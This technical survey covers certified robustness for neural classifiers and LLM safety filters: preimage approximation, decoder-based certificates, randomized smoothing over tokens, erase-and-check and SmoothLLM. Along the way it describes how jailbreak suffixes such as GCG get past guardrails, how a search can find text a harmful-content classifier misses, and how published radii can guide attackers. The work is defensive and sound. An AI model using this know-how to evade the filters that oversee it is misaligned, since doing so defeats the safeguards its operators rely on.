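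Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) used an early version of decode-and-recheck in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They mapped a sentence into the continuous space of a separate generative model, decoded nearby vectors into new sentences, and ran the system under test on each one. A sentence counted as an adversarial example only if it changed that system's output. Because the generator had learned to produce natural text, the decoded sentences tended to be readable.

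One can also search directly for any text that fails, without trying to match a counterexample vector. ZSinvert keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to a target, but the same search could keep those that the classifier scores as least harmful. Zhang and colleagues built ZSinvert on an earlier search method of this kind, whose uses include getting past guardrails. For a guardrail with a linear head, searching this way is probably a better use of computation than decoding the worst corner, although each candidate still needs a check that it is harmful. Running the known harmful prompts first takes even less computation, and it was enough to find failures in the classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tested.

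If every candidate text gets the right decision, the SAT result still doesn't show whether any allowed text causes the failure. Ruling this out would require proving that no allowed text has its representation in the failing part of the region, and decoding individual vectors cannot prove that.

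## Computing whole preimages, and certifying through a decoder

To rule out a text witness, we need to know everything that maps into the failing part of a region, which calls for methods that work on whole sets instead of single vectors. For a network f, a set of outputs O and a bounded region C of inputs, such as a box, the preimage of O is

f⁻¹(O) = {x in C : f(x) is in O}.

For a linear head, the preimage of "harmful" in the last layer's representation space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Going back through earlier layers makes the shape more complicated. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, explain how to compute it exactly for ReLU networks. If an affine layer computes y = Wx + b, the constraint a·y ≤ d on its output is equivalent to (aW)·x ≤ d − a·b on its input, so each flat face remains a single flat face. At a ReLU layer, each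 neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the method has to handle each combination of these separately. Inside a box C, the preimage is a union of polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat faces. A network with k layers of n neurons can produce as many as 2^(kn) of them.

In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an exact method to compute preimages for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. It took 53 minutes on average. Most work now approximates the preimage because exact computation is so slow.

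### Approximating from inside or from outside

An under-approximation contains only members of the preimage, and an over-approximation contains all of them. The right choice depends on whether O holds the safe or the unsafe outputs:

| | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| O = safe outputs | every input inside it is certainly safe | may contain unsafe inputs |
| O = unsafe outputs | every input inside it is a real failure, but others may exist | every input outside it is certainly safe |

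If an over-approximation of the unsafe set is empty, C contains no unsafe input at all.

PREMAP, a tool by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, computes both kinds of approximation from the linear bounds that forward verifiers use. Suppose the output is safe when f(x) ≥ 0, and a linear function stays below f throughout C. Wherever the linear function is at least zero, f is too, so those points form a polytope of inputs guaranteed to be safe, which is an under-approximation. A linear function that stays above f gives an over-approximation in the same way.

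To illustrate the steps, let f(x) = x2 − max(0, x1) be a network with one ReLU, where x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1. The safe set is the left half of this rectangle plus the triangle above the diagonal in the right half, and its area is 1.5.

1. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x1) never exceeds the straight line (x1 + 1)/2. Therefore f(x) ≥ x2 − (x1 + 1)/2.
2. The inputs with x2 ≥ (x1 + 1)/2 form a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Its area is 1, so it covers two thirds of the safe set.
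3. Splitting the rectangle at x1 = 0 removes the approximation error. On the left the ReLU outputs 0 and every input is safe. On the right it outputs x1, and the inputs with x2 ≥ x1 are safe. The two pieces together cover the whole safe set.

Real networks need many splits. PREMAP can split the input region along a coordinate or by whether a chosen neuron is on or off. It picks the piece where the approximation misses the most volume, splits it, and tunes the slopes of the linear bounds to enlarge the polytopes. The under-approximation is valid even if the algorithm is stopped early.

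INVPROP, which Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, builds over-approximations one face at a time. For a chosen direction c, it looks for a number m such that c·x ≥ m throughout the preimage. The largest such m is too expensive to compute, but any smaller one also gives a valid face. If O contains the outputs with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, then for any vector γ with no negative entries,

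min over the preimage of c·x ≥ min over C of [c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d)].

This holds because the added term is never positive for inputs in the preimage. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the right-hand side, and gradient ascent improves γ. The output constraint also narrows the ranges of intermediate neurons. Those ranges tighten one another, so INVPROP passes over the layers repeatedly.

### Network sizes and run times

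Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. PREMAP estimates it by sampling, but the polytopes themselves are sound without any sampling. These are some of its under-approximations:

| Task | Hidden layers × neurons | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 × 10 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Balancing a pole | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
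| Steering an aircraft | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Reading digits, each pixel changing by up to 0.09 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

PREMAP's result can be more informative than a verifier's report that a property fails (SAT). In a pole-balancing case where the verifier α,β-CROWN found that the property fails, PREMAP described a region that covers 94.9% of the inputs that get the right decision.

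Over-approximations usually take less effort. On the aircraft-steering task, PREMAP needed 43 polytopes and 42 seconds to enclose the preimage in 1.24 times its volume. Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a network with two inputs and two main layers of 200 neurons. A single convex region enclosing the preimage had 4.39 times its volume. Splitting the input region into four reduced this to 1.14 times in 12 seconds. They also used output constraints to tighten the bounds in an ordinary robustness proof for a network with 167,000 neurons, but did not compute a preimage for it.

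*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made PREMAP faster, mainly by splitting the neurons with the loosest linear bounds. In the tests, an attacker could repaint a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on a traffic sign, and the goal was to cover 90% of the safe patches within ten minutes. The share of cases completed rose from 50% to 85% for fully connected networks and from 36% to 70% for convolutional ones. A rival method that splits only the input coordinates completed 29% and 13%, respectively. A 6 × 6 colour patch has 108 coordinates, so halving each one would create 2^108 pieces. A single token embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, about 38 times as many.

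### Hardness and a probabilistic alternative

Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, as Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one. Their method, RF-ProVe, therefore allows a small error. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains shallow decision trees that divide the input region into boxes. It keeps a box only if n random points inside it all get the desired output. If less than a fraction R of the box gave that output, all n points would get it with probability below Rⁿ. With R = 0.995, about 1,380 points bring this bound down to 0.001.

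On the aircraft-steering task, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP reached 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume RF-ProVe returned was outside the preimage.

The proven minimum coverage, ((k − 2)/k)^N, falls quickly as the number of input dimensions N grows. Here k is the ratio of the side lengths of the true preimage's boxes to the spacing of the finest grid the method uses. With k = 10, the minimum is 26% for six dimensions and about 10^−397 for 4,096.

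For text, the error allowance matters more than the coverage. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points with no volume, so all the tokens in a box could lie in the 0.3% of its volume that is wrong. PREMAP's polytopes avoid this problem because every token inside one is certainly safe. But PREMAP's coverage figure also measures volume, so a polytope could fill 90% of the safe volume and contain no token.

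### From polytopes of embeddings to token sequences

None of these experiments uses a language model. Applying the methods to one would require linear bounds for attention, which become loose with depth. Even with perfect bounds, the calculation would stop at the embedding layer because the step before it is a table lookup, which has no slope to bound. The methods would still need a separate search for the rows of the table that lie in each polytope.

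That is easy for one token. Suppose the two-input example takes a single embedding as input, and the vocabulary has three tokens, at (−0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3). The triangle from step 2 contains only (−0.5, 0.6). The split version from step 3 also contains (0.2, 0.4), and (0.6, 0.3) is unsafe. For Llama-3.1, testing all 128,256 token embeddings against each face would take about half a billion multiplications per face. However, running the model once per candidate token is also feasible and gives the exact answer without any polytopes.

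With n tokens, the polytope lies in a space with n times as many dimensions, and the number of sequences is the vocabulary size to the power n. Listing every sequence in a polytope is out of the question for most prompts, but some useful questions about it have cheap answers. Each face has the form

a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ + … + aₙ·xₙ + b ≥ 0,

where xᵢ is the embedding at position i. Each token contributes its own term, so the lowest total is the sum of the lowest terms. If the allowed texts come from a list of substitutes for each position, we can check whether they all satisfy a face by computing one term per candidate word. Repeating this for every face proves or disproves that a polytope contains all the allowed texts. The shortcut doesn't work for a union of polytopes when the allowed texts are spread over several of them.

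For an over-approximation of the unsafe set, we need to check whether any token sequence lies inside it. Each face of the polytope requires a sum, with one number for each token in the sequence, to reach some threshold. If even the highest possible sum is too low for some face, the polytope contains no text. If each face can be satisfied separately, the polytope may still contain no text, because different sequences may satisfy different faces. Checking all the faces together is NP-hard in general, because two faces can force a sum to equal an exact target, and deciding whether one number from each position's list can add up to a target is a version of the subset-sum problem.

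Boxes are the exception because their limits apply to each coordinate separately. We can list the tokens that fit at each position, and every combination of them lies in the box. RF-ProVe returns boxes, but its guarantee about volume doesn't carry over to the tokens in those lists. A token also fits only if all of its thousands of coordinates are within the box's limits, so many lists would probably be empty or contain one token.

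### Starting from a decoder

A generative decoder D turns latent vectors, points in a continuous space, into inputs such as images. If Z is a region of latent space, we can try to prove that

g(D(z)) = y for all z in Z,

where g is now the complete classifier. The proof runs forward through the decoder and then the classifier. It needs no inverse, because every point in Z comes with the input it generates. A counterexample z is also immediately useful, since D(z) is an actual input that the classifier gets wrong.

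In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) used this design to check whether a face classifier's answer, such as "is bald", changes as the head turns. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image as two latent vectors, then decoded points on the straight line between them to produce faces at intermediate angles. A convex region around the generated images would be unsuitable because it would include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which is not a picture of a face.

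Their verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line itself through the network. Each ReLU can bend the line, turning it into a chain of segments. To limit the number of segments, the verifier replaces groups of short ones with boxes. In a small example, a chain of four segments passes through a ReLU layer and becomes six. ApproxLine encloses five of them, which represent 60% of the original line, in one box. Every point in the box gets the right label, but the sixth segment contains a point that doesn't. The proof therefore guarantees the right label for at least 60% of the line. The method scaled to networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

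Moving along a line in an ordinary latent space may change several attributes of an image at once, such as hairstyle and expression. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) reshape the latent space so that moving in one direction changes only one attribute (independence) and changes it gradually (continuity). All versions of an image under one kind of change then lie on a single latent segment, which a complete verifier can check with computation that grows polynomially rather than exponentially. For rotations and similar changes, their description of the possible images was about 60% tighter than the best earlier one. They also certified changes with no explicit formula, such as rain or closed eyes.

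These guarantees cover only inputs the decoder can produce. A real photograph of a turned head may differ from every image on the generated path, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. A guarantee about a set N of allowed inputs requires N to be a subset of D(Z), the set of inputs that the decoder generates from Z. This is the same containment condition as before, but in input space instead of representation space.

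### A semantic path without a decoder

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid training a decoder for each kind of change. Vision-language models of this type map images and captions to vectors of length 1 in a shared space, and choose the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the image vector. Two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method splits the image vector into a part in that plane, with length r, and a perpendicular remainder z⊥. It then rotates only the part in the plane:

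γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane. The difference between two class scores along this path is a sine wave plus a constant, so one can solve exactly for the angles where the decision changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, making a picture of gyoza more "triangular" leaves the label unchanged up to 0.77, after which it becomes "samosa". With "soft", the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and with "on a plate" it never changes.

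The intervals are exact for the vectors on the path, but nothing turns those vectors into images. Yang and colleagues retrieve the most similar images from a dataset as illustrations. In the "triangular" example, the closest image has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the end of the path, which corresponds to a distance of 0.4 between vectors of length 1. The certificate doesn't establish that a more triangular gyoza would produce a vector on the path, so the embedding gap remains. The certified input is also an image, although text defines the change.

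### What a text decoder would need

Yuan and colleagues write that their method extends easily to text, but they tested it on images. Continuity is the obvious obstacle. A text decoder typically scores every token in the vocabulary, picks one, and uses it as input for the next step. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, its output stays the same over a patch of latent space and then jumps to a different text. Z consists of finitely many such patches, so a verifier that has identified them all only needs to run the classifier on one text per patch.

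Finding every patch requires bounding the decoder's token scores at each step. The verifier can rule out a token if another token scores higher throughout Z. If several tokens remain, it has to follow each of them, because later scores depend on the choice. With two possible tokens at each of 20 steps, there are about a million texts to check, and with five there are about 10^14. Dividing Z into smaller pieces leaves fewer possible tokens in most of them. Averaging the embeddings of the possible tokens would restore continuity, but the classifier would then receive vectors that don't correspond to any token.

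The decoder must also be able to produce every allowed text from Z. Training alone cannot guarantee this, and Forets and Schilling point out that a learned decoder need not even invert the encoder it was trained with. We could check that each allowed text survives encoding and decoding, but this takes at least one run per text and would be as impractical as running the classifier on all of them. A decoder that picks one word from each substitution list would cover the allowed texts by construction, but its latent space would be only another way of writing the lists, and forward bound propagation already works for those.

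Zhao, Dua and Singh's search for natural adversarial examples also decodes latent vectors and tests the results, but it only samples the latent space, so it proves nothing about the texts it doesn't test.

Randomized smoothing could handle the discrete choices, because its theorem makes no assumptions about the function it smooths. We would encode a text, add Gaussian noise to the latent vector many times, decode each noisy copy into text, and take the classifier's majority decision. The theorem then gives a radius in latent space within which that majority decision cannot change. But to apply the radius to a reworded text, we would still need to know how far the rewording moves the encoder's output.

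## Certifying over tokens directly

Smoothing gives a radius in words or tokens directly if the noise is applied to the text rather than to latent vectors, so the radius doesn't have to be translated into edits. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the majority decision, and a counting argument bounds how far a few edits can shift that vote. The argument requires no inverse map, Lipschitz constant or access to the model's weights, so it also works for models available only through an API.

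### Voting over masked copies

A noisy copy of an n-word text keeps s words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask symbol. The smoothed classifier returns the decision that the ordinary classifier gives most often on such copies, and p is the share of copies that get this decision.

Suppose an attacker replaces k of the words with any other words. We can compare the two texts by keeping the same positions in both. If none of the k changed words is among those kept, the masked copies are identical and get the same decision. The chance of this is

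ρ = C(n − k, s) / C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The votes can differ only in the other draws, so the share for any decision changes by at most 1 − ρ. With two possible decisions, the majority is certain to stay the same if

p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

With more than two possible decisions, the leading one may lose a share of 1 − ρ while the runner-up gains the same amount, so the lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ).

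For a text of 20 words with five kept, the numbers are:

| Words changed | Chance that none is kept | Largest shift in the vote | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | above 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.447 | above 0.947 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.601 | above 1.101, which is impossible |

If 96% of the copies get the same decision, at least 71% still do after a one-word change and at least 51.3% after a two-word change, so the certified radius is two words. No classifier can get a radius of three at this setting, even if it gives every copy the same decision.

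Keeping fewer words raises the maximum radius, to five with two words and nine with one. But the classifier then has to label the text correctly from one or two of its twenty words.

The derivation can also be used to check published radii. Cheng and colleagues, who use masking to defend Llama-3-8B against jailbreaks, state that the lead must exceed 1 − 2ρ, but their proof gives the stricter condition 2(1 − ρ). Their recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the classifier outputs "safe" whenever that token is present, the attacker wins the vote. Without further assumptions about the classifier, no valid certificate at this setting can cover even one changed token, yet they report an average radius of 14.6. When 10% of the tokens are kept, the proof allows at most six changes, but the reported median is 28. The measured fall in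 attack success, from 84.2% to 1.2% for one attack, may still be real, but it is not a guarantee.

### Which edits each method covers

The early methods certified only against word substitutions. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, replaces words with random synonyms before the vote, and its certificate covers attackers who pick substitutes from the same kind of synonym list. RanMASK, from 2021, masks words, as in the derivation above, and its certificate covers substitutions with any word. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) also covers substitutions with any word, and uses a language model to fill in the masks so that the classifier reads ordinary sentences.

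None of these certificates apply if the attacker inserts even one word. With masking, the copy of the longer text always has an extra word or mask, so it can't match the copy of the original. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, instead deletes each word with the same probability and closes up the gaps. A word the attacker inserts leaves no trace in the copy if the noise deletes it, and neither does a word the attacker removes if the noise deletes it from the original. With a deletion rate of 90%, r edits of any kind leave no trace with probability at least 0.9^r, which replaces ρ.

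The comparison below uses RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, as the classifier. LUN and SatNews are collections for detecting unreliable news.

| Collection | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
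| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

The radii are almost the same, but CERT-ED's also cover insertions and deletions, in any combination with substitutions. Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, also certifies against insertions and deletions, but each certificate covers only one type of edit. On SatNews, CERT-ED's median certificate covers at least 10^54 texts, compared with 10^47 for RanMASK. A better classifier would not raise the radii of six for spam and LUN, which are the largest that a 90% rate allows because 0.9^7 is below one half.

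CERT-ED counts words separated by spaces, whatever tokenizer the model uses, so its guarantee is about strings. Mistyping "revolution" counts as one edit, even if the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into eight tokens.

The radius also depends on which edits an attacker can make. If the attacker can only add words, the original text must be the received text with some words removed, and removing words shifts the vote less than arbitrary edits do. For a vote of 95% to 5% at a 90% deletion rate, the formulas give a radius of 5 for arbitrary edits and 21 for additions only.

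Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, return to synonyms. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then masks some of these and fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting sentences by meaning, and counts votes only within the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radii were:

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG-News | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) |
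|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's radii are best treated as estimates, for three reasons. First, the proof requires the noised copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever their unmasked words agree, but the method replaces masked words with their own synonyms. If an attacker changes "good" to "dull" and the noise masks that position, the original gets a synonym of "good" and the altered text gets a synonym of "dull". Second, the formula contains a stability factor that Wang and colleagues approximate by assuming independence. Third, the radius counts changes to the text after a language model has shortened it, but one change to the full text could alter which words the model keeps.

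For added tokens, a guarantee is possible without any vote. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the prompt and on versions of it with tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request and an attacker appends up to d tokens. Erasing the last 1, 2, …, d tokens in turn must at some point restore the original request, which the filter flags. (This assumes that the tokenizer doesn't merge the start of the suffix with the end of the request.)

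Covering a suffix of 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the method has to try every combination of positions. For up to three insertions in a 50-token prompt, that means 20,876 runs. Each run is another chance to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate could reach 19% over 21 versions if its errors were independent.

Cheng and colleagues found that GCG, a gradient-based attack, succeeded 12.4% of the time against erase-and-check, compared with 84.2% without a defence. These successes don't violate the guarantee if the filter misses the original request or the suffix is longer than d.

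### Certification as a knapsack problem

The masking argument is based on the worst possible assumption about the classifier. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show that no proof can get a larger radius from the same vote without more information about the classifier.

They consider a detector that scores each text between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), and average its score over noisy copies of a prompt. Call the average p. The task is to find the lowest average that any detector consistent with p could give to an altered prompt. Chen and colleagues treat this as packing a knapsack:

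1. Every possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the noise produces it from the altered prompt.
2. The worst-case detector flags a selection of copies whose total weight is p. It chooses them so that their total value, which is its score on the altered prompt, is as low as possible.
3. Fractions of items are allowed, so a greedy rule is optimal. Take the items with the lowest value per unit of weight until the total weight reaches p.

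Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability β, and the attacker has changed d tokens. If a copy shows at least one of the original tokens that the attacker replaced, it cannot come from the altered prompt, so its value is zero. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β^d. The remaining copies have every changed position masked and are equally likely to come from either prompt. The greedy rule uses up the worthless copies first, which leaves a score of at least

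p − (1 − β^d).

This is the counting bound with β^d in place of ρ. The greedy selection is a possible detector, so no proof that uses only p can give a tighter bound. The same method reproduces the Gaussian formula for continuous noise.

Instead of masking a token, the noise can replace it with a random one from the vocabulary. The replacement may be the attacker's token, so the two sets of copies overlap slightly more. Except at extreme values of β, the certificate is at least as strong as with masking for the same p and β, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for detectors that output only yes or no, but don't use it in their experiments.

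The experiments turn chat models into detectors by changing the system prompt, and certify 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark called AdvBench. For each request, the researchers ran the detector on a million noisy copies with β = 0.1. The average radii were:

| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Random tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
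| Random characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The first two rows count changed tokens and the last counts changed characters. With GPT-4o and random tokens, the smoothed detector is certain to flag a typical request even after an attacker replaces about two of its tokens. The certificates don't cover insertions or deletions.

In a separate experiment on suffixes, Chen and colleagues added 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request and applied noise to everything after the request's first ten tokens. With β = 0.25 and random tokens, the average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41. This is the number of tokens an attacker may replace within the noisy region, including the rest of the request, rather than the length of a suffix the attacker may append.

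### Why the radii are small

Even a radius of two depends on a very sensitive detector. Chen and colleagues count a prompt as harmful if its average score is above 0.000046. With a detector that answers yes or no, a prompt counts as harmful if the detector flags more than about one in 21,700 of its noisy copies. To certify two changed tokens at β = 0.1, the detector must flag at least 99.005% of the original prompt's noisy copies. Certifying three requires just over 99.9%, and certifying five is impossible because 0.1^5 is smaller than the threshold.

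When Chen and colleagues recomputed their results with more ordinary thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average radii for both kinds of token noise were zero. Even at 0.1, one changed token can use up the whole margin unless the detector flags every possible copy, which no sample can establish. They chose their original, lower threshold using benign prompts, but they caution that this doesn't independently measure the false alarm rate. Anyone considering such a detector needs to know that rate, because a rule that reacts to one copy in 21,700 could flag many harmless prompts.

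More noise would increase β^d, but it also hides the words that make the request harmful. In the suffix experiment, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the average radius for random tokens from 6.41 to 11.47. At β = 1 the radius was infinite because the detector receives only the ten protected tokens. Nothing after them can affect its decision, so it would miss any harmful request that begins later in the prompt.

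Part of the limit comes from the requests themselves. If a request is harmful only because of one action and one target, replacing both words makes it harmless, and a good detector should change its answer. Chen and colleagues call the resulting ceiling the Human Bound, which is one less than the smallest number of tokens whose removal eliminates the harmful meaning. By their own annotation, it averages 2.12 tokens for the AdvBench requests, barely above the 2.02 certified for GPT-4o. On short requests, a detector with a much larger radius would flag harmless text.

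Longer prompts allow a larger certified radius, but noise that treats all tokens alike achieves only part of the possible increase. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times, so that an attacker would have to alter every repetition. At five repetitions, the estimated Human Bound rose to 14.60 tokens, while the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62. The gap comes mostly from the noise rather than the proof. Random replacement sometimes hides all the harmful words at once, and they calculate that this alone limits the radius to 7.96. Noise that spares important words might do better, but certifying it tightly remains an open problem.

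### Combining token counts with distances

Counting changed tokens gives replacing "film" with "movie" the same weight as replacing it with "bomb". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) limits both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move. It selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. It handles suffixes by padding the prompt with dummy tokens, so that appending text is equivalent to replacing dummy tokens in a prompt of fixed length.

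The embedding part of this certificate is easier to translate back into text than a radius at a later layer, because a defender needs only the embedding table to check a proposed rewording against both limits. A defender can also list the tokens within a given distance of each original token, but the small radius for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that these lists may be nearly empty. If no other useful token falls within the distance limit, that limit adds nothing to the token count.

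*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters for prompts that combine discrete text with continuous images, including memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. The attacker may append or replace up to d tokens and shift the image by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

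Separate certificates for the text and the image do not cover an attack on both. Suppose 96% of noisy copies get the leading decision, and attacking either input alone could lower this to 60%. Each certificate holds under a majority vote, but the two attacks together might lower the share below 50%. Delattre and colleagues therefore find the worst case for both at once. They multiply the likelihood ratio for the text by the one for the image and rank all noisy pairs by the product, as in the knapsack method. Because the image noise is continuous, the product varies smoothly, and a single cut-off gives the exact worst case.

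On 100 examples for which at least one method could certify something, the averages for suffix attacks were:

| Smoothing | Image radius | Suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one token changed) | 3.07 |

When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell from 1.02 tokens with text-only smoothing to 0.33 with both. These results use the same threshold of 0.000046.

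The hybrid certificate has no embedding gap because its text part counts tokens and its continuous part describes pixels, which an attacker can submit directly. But for the same reason, it doesn't help translate a radius in representation space into a guarantee about text.

### A guarantee estimated from attacks

SmoothLLM, a chatbot defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the chatbot on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack succeeded. Its original certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

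Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declines gradually and does not reach zero. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, under which a suffix with k or more changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k random changes as

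0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls below 5% at k = 6.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. The probability that at least six of these fall in the suffix is 97.8%. Multiplying this by 1 − ε = 0.95 gives a probability of at least 92.9% that a single copy defeats the attack. To reach a 95% chance of a successful defence, they recommend ten copies, but by their formula three would succeed 98.6% of the time and ten more than 99.99%.

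These figures depend on an assumption about one suffix under many random changes, but the curve fitted to the data averages over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest never do. The measured attack success rate would still be 5%, but the surviving suffixes would win every vote, and the defence would succeed 95% of the time however many copies it used. Reporting the attack success rate for each suffix separately would show whether this happens.

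The attacker in this analysis also doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows SmoothLLM is running could look for suffixes that withstand character changes, and the fitted curve would no longer apply. The knapsack certificates don't depend on how the attacker works. Chen and colleagues used them with SmoothLLM's kind of noise on a Llama-3-8B detector and certified an average of 5.26 changed characters in the suffix setting. This result covers every substitution within the certified limit, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate how often the defence stops a known kind of attack.

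### Meaning, cost and security

Edit count is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" is one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. Smoothing can also make a classifier less responsive to single words that matter. Huang and colleagues suggest this as one reason accuracy fell most on IMDB, where one "not" can reverse a review. Still, anyone can check whether a text is within two edits of another without relying on an encoder. Synonym lists make the allowed changes more likely to preserve meaning, but no method in this group covers free paraphrase.

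Sampling takes a lot of computation. CERT-ED uses 4,000 copies to certify a text, and hybrid smoothing uses 10,000, which takes about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU. Chen and colleagues used a million copies for each of 50 requests, which takes 50 million runs of the detector. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so they can be spread over any number of GPUs and need only enough memory for the model. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Using fewer samples often reduces the certified radius only a little. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their results as if they had drawn 10,000 copies instead of a million, the average radius for masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39.

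Cullen and colleagues object more fundamentally that a certificate does not guarantee security. A filter receives a prompt with no record of whether someone has already altered it, so a prompt that has already fooled the filter can also be certified. Still, if the smoothed filter certifies a prompt as "harmless" with radius k, an attacker who started from a text it would have flagged must have made more than k edits. But with radii of about two tokens, an attacker can make three changes or write a new request.

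Certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They accept that partial protection can be better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make some users neglect other safeguards. Chen and colleagues likewise want their bounds to complement red teaming, monitoring, access controls and human oversight. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable signal a certificate currently gives someone running a filter is its absence, which can mark an input for closer inspection.
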